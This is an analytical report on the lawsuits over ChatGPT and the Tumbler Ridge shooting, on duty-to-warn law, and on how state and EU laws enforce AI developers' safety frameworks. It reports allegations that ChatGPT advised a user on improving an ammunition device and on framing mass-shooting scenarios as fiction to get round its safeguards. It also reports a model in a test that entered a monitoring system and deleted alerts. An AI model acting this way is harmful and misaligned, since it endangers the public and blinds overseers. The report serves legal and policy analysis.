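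British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. It is seeking money for a replacement school, mental health care and other recovery costs, as well as a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The claim for money faces a separate obstacle, because American courts often refuse to let a government recover the cost of public services from whoever made them necessary. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

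All these cases are in federal court in San Francisco. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' suits because, it said, they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The company argued that the shooting raises questions about the province's own policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A move would probably help OpenAI, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at roughly C$500,000 and a British Columbia statute prevents courts from treating an apology such as Altman's as an admission of fault.

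OpenAI has also disputed the negligence claims directly, arguing that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It adds that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As in the Raine case, the numbers help OpenAI but are also evidence of how many warning signs the system had.

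Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on OpenAI's duty by early December 2026. On December 3 she refused to keep the chat logs entirely sealed, and said "a central issue" was how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. According to CP24, Mother Jones had reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device the user had 3D-printed and advised her on improving it. A 90-page complaint, now public, describes violent stories that ChatGPT allegedly wrote for her (Global News, *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*).

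These allegations make OpenAI look less like a bystander, so the plaintiffs may be able to establish a duty of care without relying on a promise. Aiding and abetting is harder to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's accounts and posts, because the companies had mostly been passive and treated the group like any other user. ChatGPT plays a more active part because it writes a new answer to each user, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that OpenAI knowingly helped.

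### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

The therapist's duty that OpenAI disclaims comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held Poddar briefly, decided he seemed rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

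The California Supreme Court held that the parents could sue the therapists. When a therapist concludes, or should conclude by professional standards, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The therapists' relationship with the patient was enough to create the duty, even though they had never dealt with Tarasoff. The campus police had no such relationship with Tarasoff or the patient, so they had no duty to warn her.

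California has since narrowed the rule. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county had released a young offender who said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood but didn't say which one. He then killed a child there. The court found no duty to warn because there was no identifiable victim. A 1985 statute then shielded therapists from liability for failing to warn unless the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

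The plaintiffs' case has some real similarities to the Berkeley case. People confide in ChatGPT much as they might in a therapist, and OpenAI had reviewers whose job included deciding whether a user was dangerous. If the plaintiffs' account is right, these reviewers judged the danger credible and their superiors overruled them, much as happened at Berkeley.

The differences probably matter more to a court. A therapist examines and treats patients and works in a profession with standards for assessing risk, while OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger. O'Leary's explanation of the new criteria also suggests that Van Rootselaar may not have named a target. If she did not, even a Californian therapist might have had no duty to warn, unless a court treated a school's students as identifiable victims.

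California's highest court also said in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that a judge who finds a special relationship must still ask whether policy reasons, such as the burden on defendants, count against a duty. This part of the test would matter a great deal, because a duty to protect the public from dangerous users would apply to every company that runs a popular chatbot.

### Whether reviewing the account was an undertaking

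Reports of the suits describe claims for negligence and aiding and abetting, but no separate claim based on an undertaking. The plaintiffs could still argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it began to review threats of violence. Section 324A sets out the test for services that protect third persons, and the facts fit some parts of it much better than others.

Besides publishing a policy, OpenAI ran detection software, had people read the conversations and asked them to consider a police referral. It must have known that such referrals are meant to protect third persons. But section 324A applies to someone who renders services "to another", and it is hard to say for whom OpenAI performed this review. The safety consultant in the standard example works for an employer, and a railway's watchman serves the travellers at the crossing. OpenAI could say that it reviewed the account for its own purposes,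 to keep people who break its rules off its product.

Whether OpenAI was careless depends on evidence that is still in dispute. If trained investigators recommended calling the police and executives refused because of concerns about publicity, a jury could easily find that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. The jury might not find this if the investigators applied a sensible threshold to ambiguous messages, even though the result was terrible.

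The plaintiffs must also prove that a referral would have prevented the shooting. British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But eight months passed between the ban and the attack. The plaintiffs would need evidence of what the police would have done after the call, such as visiting the home or removing any guns there.

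Even then, the plaintiffs would have to establish one of three links between the carelessness and the harm. One is that OpenAI increased the risk. OpenAI would answer that the victims were no worse off than if nobody had reviewed the account. The plaintiffs' best reply is that a ban without a referral was worse than doing nothing, because it alerted Van Rootselaar that someone had noticed her and led her to use an account the investigators were not watching. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her to present mass shooting scenarios as fiction or hypotheticals to get around its safeguards. If the ban made her harder to detect, OpenAI's review arguably did increase the danger. This argument is plausible, but the plaintiffs would need to support it with the logs of both accounts.

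A plaintiff can instead show that the defendant took over a duty that someone else owed to the victim. Nothing suggests that the RCMP or the school handed OpenAI any part of their work, and neither knew that the account existed.

The reliance argument fails for a similar reason. Unlike Stewart in *Erie*, nobody in Tumbler Ridge had reason to take OpenAI's silence as a sign of safety, and OpenAI's post about police referrals came two months after the ban. Judge Tuttle took the broader view that a publicly known service creates a duty even to people who have never heard of it, but this would not help much here, because OpenAI made its decision before it had described the service.

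California case law supports the same conclusion. In *Williams v. State of California* (1983), a piece of a passing truck's brake drum smashed a car's windscreen and injured a woman inside. She argued that the highway patrol officers who came to help had failed to investigate properly, depriving her of the chance to sue whoever was responsible. The court held that stopping to help did not create a duty to investigate, because the officers had neither worsened her position nor led her to rely on them.

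An undertaking claim over the June 2025 decision therefore looks weak, unless the ban itself made things worse. A future claim could be stronger because OpenAI now tells the public that it notifies the police, and has promised Canadian police a direct contact. A parent worried about a child's conversations with ChatGPT might reasonably assume that OpenAI would report a serious threat, and decide not to call the police.

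### The Florida State University suit

OpenAI faces a similar suit over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died. A widow alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, saying that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating the company over the shooting, Bond reports.

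OpenAI would find it harder to deny knowing about Van Rootselaar than about the Florida gunman, because its reviewers had read her conversations and banned her. In Florida, its monitoring apparently found nothing, so that case depends more on what ChatGPT told the gunman and whether OpenAI should have noticed him. If courts impose a duty only for what a company's staff have actually seen, OpenAI would be in a better position in Florida than in the Van Rootselaar case, where its monitoring worked.

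### Laws that permit reporting and laws that require it

American statutes offer two models for private companies that find evidence of danger. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing the contents. A company may disclose them to a government agency, but does not have to, if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

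The exception fits Tumbler Ridge poorly because the Act defines government agencies as American ones. A cautious company might therefore send a Canadian user's messages to the FBI rather than directly to the RCMP. Judge Corley also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it does not, OpenAI needs no exception to call the police, but its users also lack the Act's protection against other disclosures. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses has its own exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security, which also allows disclosure but does not require it.

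Child abuse images come under a stricter law. A provider that obtains actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that passes reports to the police. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation and $1 million for a later one. But the statute expressly does not require anyone to search for the material. A Canadian law of 2011 similarly imposes a duty to notify the police but not a duty to search.

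This limit partly reflects the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. If Congress ordered companies to search everyone's files, courts might treat the companies as agents of the state and exclude the evidence they found. Many companies search voluntarily.

Under the permissive model, OpenAI decides which threats to report and breaks no statute by staying silent. A reporting law on the child abuse model would have applied in June 2025 only if what the reviewers read met the law's definition of a threat. The legislature would have written that definition, rather than OpenAI, and it would have been difficult to write well. Software can match a known abuse image against a list of confirmed ones, and possessing the image is itself a crime. But a description of a shooting may be a plan, a short story or an angry person's fantasy, and the words can be identical.

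European Union law already imposes a duty of roughly this kind. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information that raises suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service is unsettled, since the Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide.

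Members of Congress have proposed American versions. A 2015 bill by Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr would have required internet companies to report terrorist activity they knew about. The See Something, Say Something Online Act, which Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced in 2020 and again in 2021, would have required companies to report messages that assist major crimes and removed Section 230's protection from those that didn't. Congress passed neither bill. In Canada, Sharma said the Tumbler Ridge case showed an "urgent need for strong national safeguards" on AI (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*), but did not propose a specific duty to report.

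### The costs of wider reporting

Reporting more users would expose many innocent people to the police. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 was planning serious violence, that would be 800 people. A detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 792 of them and about 800,000 people who were planning nothing, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. These rates are invented, but almost any realistic ones lead to the same problem, and human reviewers would have to do most of the sorting.

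Companies' reports of suspected child abuse images give some idea of the mistakes they could make when reporting threats, even though images are easier to judge. In 2022 the *New York Times* described a San Francisco father who had photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures and the company reported him. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that large numbers of reports also make it harder for the police to find the urgent ones.

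People may also stop confiding in ChatGPT. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* predicted that patients would avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts, and that more people might die as a result. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted mandatory duties to warn, and estimated that these duties raised homicides by about 5%. This is only one study, and the states that adopted them may have differed in other ways. ChatGPT is also not a therapist, so losing a dangerous user's confidence may do less harm. But it cannot steer angry people towards help if they go elsewhere.

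Holding companies liable for what they notice can discourage them from looking. OpenAI's lawyers would have had an easier case if nobody had read Van Rootselaar's messages. Prodigy had much the same problem in 1995 because it moderated users' posts. Companies still have reasons to monitor users, because they want to keep criminals off their products and avoid bad publicity. Courts can also consider what a company should have known, as the court did with therapists in *Tarasoff*, but judges may be reluctant to require a company to read its users' private conversations.

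Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to leaving the matter to the companies. He told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". California's law on companion chatbots could be one alternative. It requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users, so they cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to look for them. A similar law for threats against others would stop companies from benefiting from not knowing about those threats, but only by requiring them to monitor many more conversations.

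## How frontier safety frameworks became law

American legislators have not yet required AI companies to report dangerous users, but several states have passed laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks. Frontier developers began publishing these frameworks in 2023 as voluntary policies. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and the European Union has its own version.

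### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments at the White House. They promised to red-team their models and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to publish their models' capabilities and limits, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024.

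According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. The document did not specify who would decide when that had happened, or whether a state law would count.

Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

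The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the next eight. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and no company met more than two of the three criteria.)

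These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about how it did so got a zero, even if it had good security reasons not to disclose its measures. Other scores were probably too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no models that generate them. Some promises were too vague to score with much confidence. Meta, for example, got credit for "protecting children" because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

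### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with a search engine or a textbook, would need level 3 safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Outsiders could check this promise more easily than most of the White House commitments, because it included both a condition and a consequence. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

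Later that month, at a government summit on AI safety in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The signatories included xAI, Mistral in France and Zhipu in China. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would define thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. If it could not, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

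The promise was strong, but each company would set the threshold and judge whether its own model had crossed it. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they explained the change publicly. A company that missed the deadline or ignored its framework faced no penalty.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2, 2025, providers of new models with systemic risk have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

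The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's chapter on safety and security closely resembles the voluntary frameworks. A company that signs must write a framework, define levels of risk, decide which levels it will accept, and give the document to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of harm.

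Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act until formal European standards replace the code. A company that does not sign must find another adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission has warned that it may ask such companies for more information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not guarantee compliance, and a signatory that ignores the code loses most of the benefit of signing.

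By the start of August 2025, 26 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the initial list.

The AI Office could not enforce these duties in the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027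 to comply.

### How California arrived at SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely and to undergo an outside audit every year. A first offence that caused serious harm could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

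Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a false sense of security because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for recommendations, and their June 2025 report emphasised transparency.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, wrote SB 53 along those lines. Amendments in the legislature weakened even this bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

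The legislature wrote in the findings of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks "as an industry best practice". But it found that not all developers reported enough or consistently. A claimant in a negligence suit could cite the finding about best practice as evidence of industry custom, even against a developer too small for the law's main duties to apply.

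### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the European figure. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code* requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to review it at least once a year.

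The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Suicides like those in the chatbot lawsuits therefore fall outside the definition.

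The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. SB 53 does not set the thresholds itself. According to the Assembly committee, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks, so a company could apparently comply by disclosing that it uses no outside evaluators.

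Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but the strongest Seoul promise is missing from the statute:

| Subject | Seoul commitments (2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set thresholds at which risks would be intolerable | Describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds |
| A model whose risks remain too high | Do not develop or deploy it | Describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy |
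| Outside evaluators | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part | Describe their use, and report how far they took part in assessing each new model |
| Changes to the framework | Explain them publicly | Publish material changes with a justification within 30 days |
| Breach | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, a developer that promises in its framework to withhold a dangerous model must keep that promise. The law does not require a developer to withhold the model if it never made the promise or has since removed it from the framework.

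The 30-day rule also doesn't guarantee the public advance warning, because a company can change its framework first and publish the new version up to a month later. The company doesn't need anyone's approval for the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification.

SB 53 does not require the framework to be the policy a company published before the law existed, so a developer can write a separate framework to comply with the statute and leave a more ambitious policy voluntary. The state could then fine the developer for failing to follow the compliance framework but not for failing to follow the voluntary policy.

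### False statements and incident reports

The ban on false statements closes part of that gap. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement, in any setting, about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim could still violate the law.

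SB 53 fits safety frameworks better than the FTC's deception power does, because California does not have to show that a statement was likely to influence consumers. The law also allows a penalty for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot obtain.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed as a result. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

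The public may not learn much from these reports, because they are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

### Penalties under SB 53

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for breaking its own framework, making a false statement, failing to publish a required document or failing to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention those developers.

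A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the clause covers. Whether a penalty is substantial may therefore depend largely on how a court counts violations, as it did in New Mexico's case against Meta. SB 53 does not specify whether a developer that skips a promised test on three models has committed one violation or three.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. Their objection has some merit when the violation is a late form, though the law ties the penalty to the severity of the violation.

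Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The current attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 15, 2026, over cybersecurity incidents, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Someone injured by a model cannot collect the penalty, but SB 53 does not affect other remedies, so they can still sue for negligence and use the developer's violation of its framework as evidence.

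The law relies partly on employees to find violations. If staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report a serious danger or a breach of the law, the developer may not punish them, and those who suffer retaliation can sue and recover legal fees. The legislature removed contractors from this protection, so it does not cover outside red-teamers, who may be among the first to see that a company has skipped a promised test.

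### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. The original bill was tougher. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the original bill prohibited releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

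Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by The Paypers, a payments industry publication. New York has already opened registration for these developers.

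New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. Business groups that opposed SB 53 complained that a company might not know all the facts after 15 days, and they could make the same complaint more strongly about three. But a regulator that wants to limit the damage needs to hear about an incident early, even if the first report is incomplete. A developer covered by both laws will have to meet New York's deadline for any incident that both define as critical.

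Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, has similar requirements but adds independent audits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so they depend more on companies' own reports, whistleblowers and investigations after something has gone wrong. An Illinois auditor could discover, before anyone was hurt, that a company had skipped a test. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

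The Illinois audits could also affect the other states. A developer normally uses the same safety practices nationwide, so California's attorney general would also be interested in an auditor's finding that the developer had ignored them.

### Whether companies should write the rules they must follow

The best argument for this kind of law is that legislators cannot keep up with AI. A statute drafted in 2023 might have required detailed tests of what a chatbot tells its users and overlooked agents that can break into other companies' computers. Developers see new capabilities first and know which tests still work. They can revise a framework in weeks, while SB 53 took most of a year to pass.

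Companies in other industries have also had to write their own safety plans and follow them. Since the late 1990s, American meat plants have had to identify the points at which their products could become unsafe and write a plan to control those dangers. But federal inspectors can declare a plan inadequate. California's attorney general has narrower authority and can act if an AI developer's framework omits a required topic, but has no clear power to reject one for setting its thresholds too high.

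The EU's approach is closer to the regulation of meat plants. Its code of practice lets companies write their own frameworks, but the AI Act separately requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore tell a company that it has not done enough, even if the company has followed its own framework perfectly.

The main objection is that a company that writes a rule can also weaken it. Suppose one developer promises outside tests before every release and another promises only to consider them. If both release a model without outside tests, only the first has broken its framework. A cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to copy the second's wording, just as privacy lawyers learned to prefer vague policies.

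Anthropic supported SB 53, writing to the legislature that without such a law, developers might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". The argument is persuasive about disclosure, since large developers can no longer save money or avoid embarrassment by publishing nothing. It is less persuasive about safeguards, because SB 53 lets a company lower its standards as long as it explains why.

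Having to explain a change may still deter some companies. A developer that raises a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one has to defend the change to journalists, customers and its own staff. Complying with SB 53 does not protect a company from other claims, so a court hearing a negligence claim could also find that the new threshold fell below reasonable care. But developers have rewritten their policies several times, sometimes removing important promises, and critics allege that some have not followed the versions in force.

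### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The federal government could therefore displace parts of it through contracts, without a new statute.

Congress has considered pre-empting state AI laws several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funds from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

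In 2026 the White House again called on Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Senators Brian Schatz and Chris Murphy responded with a bill to block the executive order, according to Murphy's office.

Members of the House have tried to combine pre-emption with federal duties. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require the largest developers to publish frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The sponsors had narrowed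 the pre-emption after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases, which republishes statements from members of Congress.

Senate negotiators were considering a stronger bill. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. As of mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

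The FRONTIER Act would keep the approach of the state laws, in which a company's obligations depend largely on what it writes in its framework, and add auditors. Under the Senate draft, by contrast, a company could not escape the duty of care by weakening its framework. If Congress instead overrode the state laws without replacing them, American developers' frameworks would mostly become voluntary promises again, although deception law and the EU's rules would still apply.

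As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. Any still pending when the new Congress begins in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control, which they think could also lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

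## Whether developers keep to their frameworks, and how they rewrite them

Since California's SB 53 took effect, most public accusations that a developer has broken its own framework have come from the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that compares AI companies' safety policies with what they release. It accused OpenAI of violating the law with four releases in 2026, and says xAI and Google also departed from their frameworks. The companies reply that they followed their rules or that the rule did not apply.

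### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it has used since 2023 to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI gives this rating to models that can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable security flaws.

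OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the risks and required safeguards for each rating. For a High cyber rating, it requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale use inside the company. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released a model with this rating without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

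OpenAI answered that it needs these safeguards only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. In the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the table's column on risks, where it applies to one of two risks, but the column on safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule fairly well, since a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape its developer's control. But an employee who followed the list of required safeguards would have concluded that the High rating was enough to require them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode,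 wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, reports that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, reached the same conclusion.

Courts usually interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it. No court has decided whether to interpret safety frameworks the same way.

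Even on its own reading, OpenAI had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for this. Its safety report contains evidence on both sides. US government testers found that the model was still making new discoveries after tens of hours on difficult hacking tasks. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the system that was monitoring the attack, and deleted the alerts. However, the model solved none of the problems in an outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage its research.

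If the High rating was enough to trigger the safeguards, OpenAI's own report would help California prove a breach. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes.

OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

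### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU code of practice. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for each of these except manipulation.

In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It also said it shares its findings in its frameworks and in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models.

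The allegation is weaker for some categories than for others. OpenAI wrote in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when it launches a model, but it did not clearly promise to publish the tier itself. OpenAI also rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, whose definition of Critical is almost word for word the new framework's definition of Tier 3. Readers can therefore work out Astra's cyber tier by comparing the two documents.

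Loss of control is a more serious omission, because the Preparedness Framework has no overall rating for it that a reader could convert into a tier. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. This comparison is useful evidence, but it does not establish how dangerous either model is. A model reaches Tier 2 partly by being able to "reliably evade detection", and a model that behaves better may still be able to do that.

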